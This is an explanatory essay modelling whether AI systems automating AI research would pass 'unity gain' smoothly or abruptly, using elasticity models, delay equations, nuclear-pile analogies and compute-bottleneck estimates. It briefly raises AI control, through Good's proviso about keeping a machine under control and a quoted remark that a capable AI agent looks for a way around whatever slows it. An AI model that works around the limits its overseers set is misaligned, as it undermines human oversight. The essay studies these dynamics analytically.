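# Do bottlenecks make AI's crossing of unity gain a smooth transition or a break?

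## What does it mean for AI research to cross unity gain?

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the work of designing, training and testing AI systems, and AI systems now do part of that work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (Favaro and Clark, 2026) reports that by May 2026 its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase. This creates a feedback loop in which better AI makes research more productive, and more productive research makes better AI. But research also tends to get harder as researchers use up the easy discoveries, which slows this loop.

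The *feedback gain* of the loop is how much further research productivity an improvement in AI produces, relative to the extra difficulty it leaves behind. When the two are equal, the gain is one and the loop is at *unity gain*, an engineering term for a circuit whose output signal is as strong as its input. The effects of an improvement die away below unity gain and grow above it.

### From Good's machine to "RSI"

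The statistician I. J. Good gave the idea its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He argued that an ultraintelligent machine would far surpass any human at every intellectual activity, including designing machines. It could therefore design better machines, and there would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky (2013) quotes this argument in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. Good expected ultraintelligent machines to design all the machines that came after the first. He called the first one the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Vinge (1993) keeps this proviso in *Technological Singularity*.

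"Unquestionably" is too strong, because a machine's ability to improve its own design does not determine how large the improvement will be or how much harder the next one will be. Yudkowsky framed this as a question of quantity, which he called the returns on cognitive reinvestment, and illustrated it with the first nuclear pile, built in Chicago in 1942. The key number was k, the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces. While k stayed below one, each withdrawal of the control rod raised the neutron level to a new plateau. At k = 1.0006, the level kept rising, doubling every two minutes until Enrico Fermi's team shut the pile down.

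That slow pace depended on the roughly 0.6% of neutrons that arrive late. If the prompt neutrons alone had given the same k, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky offers the pile as an illustration and says he is not arguing by analogy, but it does show that whether a loop has passed one is a separate question from how fast it then runs. A pile above one grows exponentially, whereas in the models of AI research below, growth is exponential at one and faster than exponential above it.

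Yudkowsky also popularised the term *recursive self-improvement*, or RSI, in the 2000s. The term is now widely used, with several meanings. Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham classified these in a July 2026 note for METR, a research organisation that measures what frontier AI systems can do. Some people, including Elon Musk and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, use it whenever model capabilities feed back into model improvements in any way, and by that standard RSI has already happened. The programmer Willison (2026) also uses it in this loose sense on his weblog, for AI systems that help to train their successors.

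Nathan Lambert reserves the term for feedback strong enough to make growth super-exponential. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), he sets three conditions: the loop is closed, it amplifies itself, and it keeps running without losing efficiency. He expects friction to break all three, and calls the result "lossy" self-improvement. Favaro and Clark instead require an AI system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, and write that "we are not there yet". In *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham (2026) notes that Clark's newsletter distinguishes this "maximalist" RSI from a "prosaic" kind, a compounding speed-up in AI labs' productivity.

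So two people can agree on every fact about a laboratory and still disagree about whether RSI is happening there. Whitfill and Cunningham dropped the term for technical purposes and instead use *self-sustaining acceleration*, which means progress that keeps speeding up without growth in hardware, human researchers or any other input from outside the loop.

### The loop as a product of elasticities

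To determine when that happens, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) breaks the loop into links that are measurable in principle. Each link's strength is an elasticity, the percentage change in an output that follows a 1% change in an input.

They start from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Let *A* be algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability, and let *R* be research effort. In its usual form the model is

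$$\frac{dA}{dt} = R^{\lambda}A^{1-\beta}, \qquad\text{so the growth rate of } A \text{ is}\quad \frac{R^{\lambda}}{A^{\beta}}.$$

Here λ is the percentage by which 1% more effort raises the pace of discovery, and β is the percentage by which a 1% increase in *A* lowers the growth rate. The ratio λ/β, written *r*, is the *returns to research effort*. It is the number of times AI software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

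In Jones's setting the effort comes from people. The new element is that AI capability, *C*, also supplies effort, and that *C* itself depends on *A*. One trip round the loop therefore passes from efficiency to capability, from capability to research effort, and from effort back to efficiency. Multiplying the links gives the gain:

$$\text{gain} = r \times \varepsilon_{R,C} \times \varepsilon_{C,A}$$

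where ε with subscripts *R,C* is the response of research effort to capability, and ε with subscripts *C,A* is the response of capability to efficiency. If the product exceeds one, the growth rate rises as *A* rises, with everything outside the loop held still. If it equals one, growth is exponential. If it is less than one, growth slows and fizzles out. One weak link is enough to keep the whole product down.

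The formula is simpler when research is fully automated. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, suppose that AI does all the work on a fixed stock of chips. Doubling the software's efficiency then lets the same chips run twice as many automated researchers. Effort rises in proportion to *A*, so the last two links multiply to one and the gain is *r*. Progress accelerates if *r* is above one, but historical estimates cannot settle whether it is. Chan and colleagues concede that the proportionality is less certain when better software produces smarter researchers instead of more of them. Their *r* also counts only labour and holds the chips constant, so it is lower than the *r* Cunningham and colleagues use, which counts all research inputs together.

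Cunningham and colleagues give rough numbers for the product, measuring capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. In their data, algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both roughly tripled each year, which puts *r* near one. In the same data, raising the index by one point takes about 15% better algorithms. So the loop sustains itself only if each extra point raises research productivity by at least 15%.

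Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, the benefit to engineers was not clearly above zero. Anthropic staff have since reported a fourfold *labour uplift*, meaning that they work four times as fast with AI help. Spread over the 16 points, that is a compounded increase of about 9% per point so far, which puts the gain near 0.6.

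This figure could be too high or too low. The fourfold uplift is self-reported and probably too high, and it applies to people's tasks, which are only part of research effort. But an average over 16 points hides any recent rise, and Cunningham and colleagues think the return per point is increasing. The value of *r* matters most. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that efficiency across the whole training process improves tenfold a year. Using that estimate instead of the tripling, with the growth of research inputs unchanged, lowers the bar from 15% to about 7%, below the 9% observed. Growth in research inputs may have sped up too, which would raise the bar again. The calibration is better evidence of which numbers are missing than of whether the loop's gain is above or below one.

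### Three events that are easy to confuse

Progress can speed up, it can become able to keep speeding up with hardware fixed, and AI can take over every task of AI research. These are three separate events, though people often talk as if they were one. A small invented example shows how the first two differ.

Suppose that each 1% gain in software efficiency lets a given stock of chips run 1% more automated researchers, but also makes the next 1% take 2% more effort. The gain is then one half. If efficiency starts at 100 and rises by 10 in the first year, a fixed stock of chips adds 10 every year, and twice as many chips add 20.

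| Year | Efficiency, chips fixed | Growth | Efficiency, chips doubling yearly | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 10% | 110 | 10% |
| 2 | 120 | 9% | 130 | 18% |
| 3 | 130 | 8% | 170 | 31% |
| 4 | 140 | 8% | 250 | 47% |
| 5 | 150 | 7% | 410 | 64% |

When the chips keep doubling, progress accelerates every year while the gain stays at one half. If the purchases stop after year five, growth falls to 39% and then to 28%. With a fixed number of chips, the effects of an improvement die away. If one of two identical laboratories gets a free discovery and starts at 110 instead of 100, its 10% lead shrinks to 5% by the time the other laboratory reaches 200.

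The world's AI computing capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, so rapid or even accelerating progress is weak evidence about the gain. Burtsev's *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches the same conclusion from a model of stability, and adds that a loop can cross the threshold before anyone sees progress accelerate.

*Full automation*, in which AI does every task of AI research, does not guarantee self-sustaining acceleration. In the example above, AI does all the research, but growth still fades with a fixed supply of chips, so Good's inference fails. Full automation could still speed research up enormously before progress slows from its new peak, as it would with *r* below one. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone has the computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (word fragments) a day, and that a researcher's day of work takes about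 500,000. That is equivalent to about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, if expert-level systems need no more computing power to run than today's.

Self-sustaining acceleration also does not require full automation. The product of elasticities can reach one while people still do some of the research, as long as the links are strong enough with the number of people held fixed. Full automation may also have no single, clear date. Ajeya Cotra, whose milestones Cunningham quotes, distinguishes three points: "adequacy", when AI could barely keep a field going without people; "parity", when losing the AI would slow the field more than losing the people; and "supremacy", when removing the people would raise output.

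Self-sustaining acceleration that comes from better software alone is called a *software intelligence explosion*, a term that Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) brought into use. The meaning of "intelligence explosion" also varies. Chan and colleagues use it for the compression of years of progress into months or less, and they treat self-sustaining acceleration as necessary for a software-driven explosion. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term for the mathematical extreme in which capability reaches infinity in finite time.

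### Four things "a break" may mean

Any claim of a break has to specify what breaks, such as algorithmic progress or economic output. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities that help improve algorithms from the broad ones that drive economic output. Only the narrow ones enter the condition for accelerating algorithmic efficiency, so the laboratories could go through an upheaval that barely affects the wider economy. Even when they agree on what breaks, people make four different claims.

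One is a *jump in capability*, in which a system is far better than its predecessor, with nothing in between. People who believe in an intelligence explosion need not expect such a jump. Forethought's Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson say their analysis does not depend on discontinuous jumps, because ordinary improvements feeding back on themselves would be enough.

Capability may also rise without a jump but with a *sudden change in the growth rate*, such as from doubling yearly in one season to doubling monthly in the next. A well-known 2018 test by the AI researcher Paul Christiano concerns the growth rate of the whole economy. He calls a takeoff slow if world output completes a four-year doubling before its first one-year doubling begins. A slow takeoff can therefore still lead to an economy that doubles in a year.

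A *change in long-run behaviour* is a switch between growth that fades, growth that holds steady and growth that accelerates on its own. The switch can be barely noticeable when it happens. With β at one and research fully automated, ten doublings of efficiency lower the growth rate by about 7% if the gain is 0.99, and raise it by about 7% if the gain is 1.01. Acceleration also can't continue forever, since *r* must drop below one before computation reaches its physical limits. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" before that, when AI speeds up only some parts of the work and those parts run out of room to improve. For example, code that already runs at half its maximum efficiency can only double in efficiency.

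The last kind of break is *change too fast for institutions to respond*, measured against the speed of legislatures, regulators and factories. Chan and colleagues give an example from biology. AI might speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to one patient after another. This kind of break could happen without the gain reaching one, since enough new chips could cause it on their own. But a loop whose gain edged past one from a low starting speed might leave institutions years to prepare.

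## Does progress jump when the gain passes one?

Whether anyone would notice the gain passing one depends on how quickly improvements multiply below and above that point. Working this out requires a model that includes time. Burtsev offers a small one, in which there is a delay before an improvement makes research more productive.

### A growth rate that passes through zero

Let *x* be the capability of AI at research. Burtsev measures it by cost: *x* is the average logarithm of the factor by which the cost of a fixed set of tasks has fallen, so when *x* rises by 0.1 the same work costs about 10% less. Progress follows

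$$\frac{dx}{dt} = b \, f[x(t)] \, e^{\Phi[x(t-\tau)]}.$$

Here *b* is the research productivity that people, chips and money supply from outside the loop. The function *f* falls as researchers use up the easy discoveries. The exponential factor is the help that AI gives. It depends on capability a time τ earlier, because people must test an improvement, train it into a new system and deploy that system before it speeds up anyone's work.

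Four quantities describe the loop at a given moment. The speed of progress, *v*, is the current value of *dx/dt*. Hardening, *h*, is the rate at which *f* falls as capability rises. If *h* is 2, a rise of 0.01 in *x* makes further research about 2% less productive. The realised gain, *g*, is the rate at which a rise in *x* increases research productivity once that rise has fed back through the loop. The delay is τ.

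Burtsev splits *g* into a potential gain and operational closure, the fraction of that gain that survives the development process. If a laboratory's models write good code faster than its staff can review it, the potential gain is high but closure is low. Closure can be high even with many people still at work, provided they evaluate and integrate the AI's contributions efficiently.

Now suppose a free discovery lifts capability by a small amount ξ above the path it would have followed. Hardening wears this lead down at the rate *vh*, since whoever holds it is now working on harder problems. Feedback adds to the lead at the rate *vg*, in proportion to its size a time τ ago:

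$$\frac{d\xi}{dt} = -vh\,\xi(t) + vg\,\xi(t-\tau).$$

To find how fast the lead grows, try a solution that grows at a constant rate *s*, so that ξ is proportional to $e^{st}$. Substituting it gives

$$s + vh = vhR\,e^{-s\tau}, \qquad R = \frac{g}{h}.$$

Burtsev calls *R* the reproduction number, as epidemiologists do for infections. This *R* is the feedback gain in another notation and is unrelated to the *R* used earlier for research effort. If *h* is the β of Jones's model and *g* is λ times the other two links, *R* equals the product of elasticities that Cunningham and colleagues use.

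At *R* = 1 the equation has the solution *s* = 0, whatever the speed or the delay. Close to that point *s* is small, so $e^{-s\tau}$ is nearly 1 − *s*τ, and rearranging gives

$$s \approx \frac{vh(R-1)}{1+vhR\tau}.$$

The top of the fraction shrinks to zero as *R* approaches one from either side, and the bottom never falls below one. So a loop slightly past the threshold amplifies improvements slightly, and there is no value of *R* at which the rate leaps. With *vh* at 1 per year and a delay of half a year, the full equation gives these rates:

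| R | Growth rate of a lead, per year | What happens to the lead |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −0.07 | halves in 10 years |
| 1.0 | 0 | stays the same |
| 1.1 | 0.06 | doubles in 11 years |
| 1.5 | 0.29 | doubles in 2.4 years |
| 2.0 | 0.53 | doubles in 1.3 years |

Differentiating the model with *b* fixed shows that the speed of progress follows the same equation as the lead. At these values, progress would slow by about 7% a year in a laboratory with *R* at 0.9 and speed up by about 6% a year in one with *R* at 1.1. Growth in computing capacity could easily hide the difference.

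More chips and more staff raise *v*, which strengthens hardening and feedback equally, so *R* doesn't change. Once *R* is above one, they make a lead grow faster, but only up to a ceiling of ln *R*/τ, because each trip round the loop takes at least τ and multiplies the lead by at most *R*. With *R* at 2 and a half-year delay, the ceiling is 1.39 per year, or one doubling every six months. With the same values, making research ten times as fast would raise the growth rate only from 0.53 to 1.17 per year. Without the delay, the rate would rise from 1 to 10.

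Delay also removes the infinity in simpler models. Without a delay, *s* is proportional to *v*, so the faster progress goes, the faster it speeds up, and capability becomes infinite on a definite date. With a fixed delay, the speed of progress can grow exponentially at most. The philosopher Toby Ord proves a more general version in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). He calls the time for one trip round the loop the *generation time*. He shows that capability can reach infinity by a finite date only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough for infinitely many trips to fit in. Otherwise capability stays finite on every date, though it can still grow faster than exponentially, even doubly exponentially. Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero.

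All this applies to small leads over short periods. Burtsev also ran the full model over decades, with capability starting at 0 today and a fixed limit of 1. He put artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning broad competence, at 0.5 and artificial superintelligence (ASI) at 0.8. The table adds the highest value of *R* that his formula gives for each run.

| Potential gain | Highest R | Years to AGI | Years from AGI to ASI |
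|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

The 24 years come from expert surveys, and the potential gains aren't based on any measurement, so only the comparison between rows is informative. The run that barely crosses one falls back below it well before AGI, though it keeps the progress it made. The run in the last row starts with *R* at 3.75, far above the threshold, but its progress at first quickens by only about 20% a year, because research is slow to begin with and *vh* is just 0.08. More than four years later, the same run goes from AGI to ASI in under six months. A system can therefore be past unity gain for years before its progress speeds up dramatically.

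### Ten doublings on the same chips

Burtsev's model holds the delay fixed. In a simpler calculation without the delay, only the research takes time, and paths with gains on either side of one still separate slowly. The calculation again assumes that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, so the gain equals *r*.

By definition, cumulative effort has to double for efficiency to double *r* times. One doubling of efficiency therefore multiplies cumulative effort by $2^{1/r}$, and each doubling needs $2^{1/r}$ times as much effort as the one before. But the chips now run twice as many automated researchers. The time for each doubling is therefore

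$$\frac{2^{1/r}}{2} = 2^{1/r-1}$$

times the time for the last. This factor is above one when *r* is below one, and the other way round.

Six months is a reasonable starting value for a first doubling. Forethought estimated this for recent language models by taking the midpoint between two doubling times, about eight months for training efficiency and about four months for the efficiency of running the models.

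| r | Second doubling | First four doublings | First ten doublings | Tenth doubling alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 7.1 months | 32 months | 148 months | 29 months |
| 1.0 | 6 months | 24 months | 60 months | 6 months |
| 1.2 | 5.3 months | 20 months | 38 months | 2.1 months |

The three paths look alike for the first year or so. At the second doubling, the top and bottom rows differ by less than two months, which is well within the error of any measurement of software efficiency. The gap grows to a year by the fourth doubling, when software is 16 times as efficient, and to nine years by the tenth, when it is about a thousand times as efficient. If automated researchers duplicate one another's work, so that twice as many produce less than twice the progress, the factor moves closer to one and the paths take even longer to separate.

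In the bottom row, all the doublings together take no more than 55 months, however many there are. Progress again becomes infinite in finite time, which requires doublings that take days, then hours, then seconds. Training runs take months, and Forethought treats this as one of the two main obstacles to a software intelligence explosion, though it expects better algorithms to shorten the runs. A real laboratory with *r* at 1.2 would follow the bottom row until it could not shorten its cycle any further.

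The starting speed deserves as much attention as *r*. Software efficiency doubled every six months when humans did most of the research, and a far larger automated workforce would probably start faster. If the first doubling took one month, every figure in the table would shrink by a factor of six. Software would become a thousand times as efficient in about two years with *r* at 0.8, and in about six months with *r* at 1.2. People living through the first case would probably call it an explosion, even though the loop never reached unity gain.

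### How much feedback does below one

A loop below one can also add a great deal to what people put into it. Say that each improvement leads, one round later, to *k* further improvements of the same size. These lead to *k*² more, and so on. If *k* is below one, the total is

$$1 + k + k^2 + k^3 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-k}.$$

With *k* at 0.5, every improvement people make from outside the loop eventually has twice its direct effect. The multiplier is five at 0.8, ten at 0.9 and a hundred at 0.99. The same multiplier appears in Burtsev's equation, where a steady outside push to capability produces a lead that settles at 1/(1 − *R*) times the lead it would produce without feedback.

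So feedback accounts for most of the total well before the gain reaches one, and equal increases in the gain have larger and larger effects along the way. Increasing the gain from 0.5 to 0.6 raises the total from 2 to 2.5, while increasing it from 0.8 to 0.9 raises the total from 5 to 10.

But large totals take a long time to build up. With *k* at 0.99, half of the eventual hundredfold effect takes 69 rounds to arrive, or more than 34 years at half a year per round. At *k* = 1 the formula gives an infinite total, but nobody could ever observe it, because only finitely many terms of the endless series will have been added by any date.

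Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, find a similar pattern in a model of the whole economy. Growth becomes explosive once AI does 13% of the tasks in every sector, but 8% is enough to double the growth rate. Just past the threshold, output may still take many decades to run away. The two percentages are low because the model assumes that tasks only people can do never hold the rest back. The more relevant result here is that growth speeds up a lot before the threshold and doesn't jump when AI crosses it.

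### The first nuclear pile

The best-known argument that crossing one is a break comes from Yudkowsky's 2008 blog post *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, which used the Chicago pile as an example five years before the paper on returns to cognitive reinvestment. He grants that a cycle which repeats the same step ought in one sense to behave continuously, but he insists on the difference between a *k* of 0.9994 and a *k* of 1.0006. If Fermi had assumed that 57 layers of uranium and graphite would behave much like 56, he argues, the pile would have endangered the University of Chicago.

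Some uranium atoms split spontaneously, so a trickle of neutrons always feeds the pile. When *k* is below one, the pile multiplies that trickle by 1/(1 − *k*), which is about 1,700 when *k* is 0.9994. Fermi could therefore point to a spot on the chart that morning and predict that the trace would rise to it and level off.

Suppose two piles start with no neutrons and receive the same trickle, with *k* at 1.0006 in one and 0.9994 in the other. Suppose also that their rates are equal and opposite, with a doubling time of two minutes for the pile above the threshold. After half a minute, that pile's reading is 19% higher than the other's. After two minutes it is twice as high, and after 28 minutes, the length of Fermi's run, it is 16,000 times as high. Yudkowsky is right about the 28 minutes, but an observer with only the first 30 seconds of a noisy trace would have struggled to tell the piles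 apart.

The growth rate of neutrons in a nuclear pile doesn't jump at one either. *Criticality and time constants* (Craig, 2006) gives this rate as *k* − 1 divided by the time each neutron generation takes. It passes through zero as smoothly as Burtsev's rate does. A pile is dangerous because the generations are so short. If each one takes a thousandth of a second, a *k* of 1.01 multiplies the neutrons 22,000-fold in a second.

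Delayed neutrons kept Fermi's pile from growing abruptly. In a reactor like his, prompt neutrons take about 100 microseconds per generation and delayed ones about 13 seconds, according to *Nuclear Reactions* (Denker, 2021). Few neutrons are delayed, but they raise the average to nearly a tenth of a second, several hundred times the prompt figure. The pile also could not grow without them. Yudkowsky puts *k* at 0.9946 for prompt neutrons alone, so each delayed neutron started a chain that produced about 185 neutrons and then died out, and the reaction had to wait for the next delayed one. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, on the If Anyone Builds It site, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, puts the margin between a pile that just sustains itself and one that needs no delayed neutrons at 0.65%, and Fermi used less than a tenth of that margin.

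The counterpart in AI research is the generation time, which differs from one feedback loop to another. Ord lists loops that take seconds, such as an AI rewriting its own scaffold (the program that gives a model its tools and instructions). Better methods of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from text, take months to produce results. A successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines would take decades. As with the pile, the question is whether the gain from the fast loops exceeds one by itself or only with the slow loops included.

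In Burtsev's equation, how fast a lead grows depends on which loop supplies the gain, even when the total gain is the same. Suppose the fast loop has a delay of a week and the slow loop half a year, with enough researchers and chips that waiting is the only limit. Their contributions to *R* add up to 1.1. If the slow loop supplies all of it, a lead takes 3.6 years to double. If the fast loop supplies 0.9 and the slow one 0.2, the lead doubles in eight months, because each slow improvement sets off a string of fast ones, much as each late neutron did. If the fast loop supplies the whole 1.1, the lead doubles in about seven weeks.

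Yudkowsky used the term "prompt critical" in 2013 for an AI that can reinvest its improvements on short timescales, without waiting for a new chip factory. By that standard, every software intelligence explosion is prompt. But its loops would still include training runs, so training might delay it even though factories don't. Ord doubts that the fastest loops alone could keep the gain above one for long. An AI that keeps redesigning its scaffold without changing the model inside would soon run out of things to improve.

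Fermi's pile differs from AI research in other ways too. Fermi set *k* from outside with a control rod, and extra neutrons did not change it. In AI research, improvements can change *g*, *h* and τ, so the loop can move itself across the threshold in either direction, and a delay that limits it now may shrink. The supplement considers a nuclear version of this danger, in which an unknown effect appears only at high intensity and pushes *k* from 1.0006 to 1.02 before anyone can drop in the emergency cadmium. No such effect appeared, and Fermi had calculated beforehand that *k* would reach one between layers 56 and 57. Nobody can do that calculation for AI research, and Burtsev had to choose his values for the gain and hardening because he had no estimates.

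Yudkowsky concedes in the 2008 post that the comparison is inexact because a programmer can't apply the same improvement to the same line of code twice, and a *k* for AI could only be an average over many different inventions. In 2013 he adds that a capable agent looks for a way around whatever is slowing it down, while uranium bricks do nothing to push the control rod back out.

### Where the sharp change lies

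If *g* and *h* stay as they are, the long-run outcome does change abruptly at a gain of one. Growth fades at any gain below one, even 0.999, and speeds up at any gain above it.

Those different outcomes take time to appear, and the closer the gain is to one, the longer they take. After ten rounds, one improvement has grown to a total of 10.5 times its original size if *k* is 0.99, and 11.6 times if *k* is 1.01. After 100 rounds the totals are 64 and 173, and after 1,000 rounds they are 100 and 2.1 million. Two gains on either side of one will give nearly the same result by any given date if they are close enough together, but with enough time the gap between their results grows without limit.

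The growth rate changes smoothly with *R*, but the equation doesn't require *R* itself to change slowly. A new training method could raise a laboratory's *R* from 0.9 to 2 with a single model, and the growth rate of a lead in the first table would then go from −0.07 to 0.53 per year. If the method works by raising *g*, progress continues from its existing speed and starts to accelerate after the delay. The curve bends sharply upwards because the gain has jumped well past one.

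## Can limits on computing power, experiment time or data hold the loop back?

An automated researcher with an idea for a better training method still has to test it, which takes chips, data and possibly weeks of experiment time. Extra AI labour doesn't directly supply any of these. How much the limits on them reduce the gain depends on how well good researchers can manage with less.

### Ideas need tests, and tests need chips

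The argument that computing power could hold the loop back comes mainly from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. Hardware and AI software have improved at similarly rapid rates, and Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* offers one explanation. Faster hardware lets researchers try more complex ideas, and some of those ideas make software more efficient. If so, software progress would slow once hardware stopped improving. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* adds that, among fields of software, AI has had both the fastest growth in computing power for experiments and the fastest software progress, each about three- to fourfold a year.

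As Epoch AI concedes, this match can't show whether more researchers could have made up for fewer experiments. A popular field buys more chips and also hires more people, so compute and progress would rise together either way. What matters for a loop on fixed hardware is how much faster progress gets when labour grows and compute doesn't. Economists often describe this with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution:

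$$Y = \left[\gamma K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\gamma)L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right]^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

Here *Y* is effective research effort, *K* is computing power for experiments, *L* is labour and γ is the weight on compute. The elasticity σ measures how easily one input replaces the other. If σ is below one, the exponent (σ − 1)/σ is negative, so the labour term shrinks towards zero as labour grows. That leaves only the compute term, and *Y* approaches a ceiling:

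$$Y_{\max} = \gamma^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}K$$

Epoch AI knew of no good estimate of σ for AI research, so it borrowed one from US manufacturing, where Oberfield and Raval (2014) put the elasticity between labour and capital at 0.7. With equal weights and *K* at 1, the ceiling is 2 to the power 0.7/0.3, which is about 5. If progress is proportional to *Y*, unlimited AI labour on today's chips would make it five times as fast as now. The ceiling is very sensitive to σ:

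| σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 100,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 5/6 (0.83) | 2.8 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| 10/11 (0.91) | 3.0 | 18 | 66 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 316 | no ceiling |

Under the same formula, the gain starts to fall long before progress reaches the ceiling. With σ at 0.7, complementarity would end a runaway early, if it allowed one at all. At first, 1% more labour speeds research up by 0.5%, but this response falls to 0.27% once labour has grown tenfold and to 0.05% after a thousandfold increase. The gain is *r*, counting all research inputs together, multiplied by that response. So *r* would have to be above 2 for a runaway to start, above 3.7 for it to survive the first tenfold increase in labour, and above 20 for it to survive a thousandfold one.

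An elasticity of one would remove the ceiling, but Ho and Whitfill show in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that the loop would still lose most of its strength if compute were fixed. At σ = 1, the response to labour stays constant at labour's weight in research, which they estimate from spending. About two thirds of a leading laboratory's research budget goes on compute and one third on labour, so holding compute fixed divides *r* by three. Epoch AI leaves out this reduction when it writes as if an elasticity of one would remove the obstacle.

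In their figures for OpenAI after the release of ChatGPT, spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and staff about 2.3-fold, while software efficiency across the field roughly tripled each year. Those rates put *r* near 0.96 and the gain on fixed chips near 0.3. Software may have improved faster. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with a range from twofold to fiftyfold. Tenfold progress would raise the gain to 0.67, and about 32-fold progress would raise it to one.

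So the compute limit can hold the gain below one even without a ceiling. The calculation assumes that a company's spending reflects what each input contributes, as it would in a competitive market. It also assumes that better software doesn't let the same chips run more useful experiments, and most of the dispute is about this second assumption.

### What four companies bought

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, replaced the manufacturing figure with an estimate based on data about AI companies. Their 27 company-years of data cover DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023.

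Their method infers σ from what companies buy. Chips have become much cheaper relative to researchers. A company that can easily replace people with chips will respond by buying many more chips per employee, while a company that needs both in fixed proportions will barely change the mix. With *H* for headcount, *w* for the wage and *p* for the price of compute, cost minimisation gives

$$\ln\frac{K}{H} = \sigma \ln\frac{w}{p} + \text{constant}.$$

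The slope of that line is σ, which Whitfill and Wu estimate at 2.58 (standard error 0.34). At that value, labour would be a good substitute for compute, and a software intelligence explosion would need only an *r* above one.

In their second version, Whitfill and Wu replace compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, because a laboratory may need larger experiments to learn anything useful as frontier models grow. They calculate this number by dividing the company's research compute by the compute in its frontier training runs, then multiplying by a factor *x* for how well researchers can extrapolate from smaller tests. If tests at a thousandth of frontier size are good enough, *x* is 1,000. This version gives a σ of −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.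 If σ is zero, extra labour adds nothing unless the number of near-frontier experiments grows too.

The two versions give different results because the prices they use moved in opposite directions relative to wages. Compute became cheaper relative to wages, and companies spent a growing share of their budgets on it, as they would if chips could replace people. But training runs grew so fast that the price of one frontier-sized experiment rose faster than wages. By that measure, companies were spending a growing share of their budgets on something whose relative price was rising, so they probably can't do without it.

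Each result survives most of the checks that Whitfill and Wu ran:

| Data or method | σ with compute as the input | σ with frontier experiments as the input |
|---|---|---|
| All data | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Price changes inferred from local wages | 2.77 | 0.13 |

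They describe all the results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below one rather than above it. Taken literally and with equal weights, 0.89 would limit progress to about 300 times its present speed, still far above the fivefold limit that manufacturing suggests.

The data are weak. Outsiders don't know how much computing power these companies used for research, so Whitfill and Wu divided estimates of training compute by three for every company in every year, because the news site The Information had reported that ratio for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption matters most in the second version, where it makes the number of frontier experiments constant, and they warn that this estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The headcounts include product and operations staff, and many of the wages come from job postings and salary websites. The analysis also treats all labour as equally good,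 so it doesn't cover the effect of smarter or faster researchers.

Whitfill and Wu have better data for the first version. But if raw compute were the right input, adding the size of training runs to the regression should not change the estimate of σ, yet doing so lowers it from 2.58 to −0.10. This is a strong reason to doubt the first version, though it doesn't establish the second. The factor *x* may matter more than either estimate. A constant *x*, however large, changes nothing in the model, but if AI researchers keep getting better at learning from small tests, *x* rises and the same chips can run more useful experiments.

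### Getting more experiments from the same chips

Tom Davidson's main reply to the computing argument relies on this possibility. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), he argues that research needs experiments, and that chips matter only as a way to run them. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Labour and experiments then grow together, and the ceiling rises with them.

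Extending the earlier calculation slightly shows how much depends on this. Let *m* be the percentage by which the number of useful experiments rises when software efficiency rises by 1%. If σ is one and compute has two thirds of the weight, the gain on fixed chips is *r* × (1/3 + 2*m*/3).

| | *m* = 0 | *m* = 0.5 | *m* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *r* = 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.0 |
| *r* = 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
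| *r* = 2 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 2.0 |

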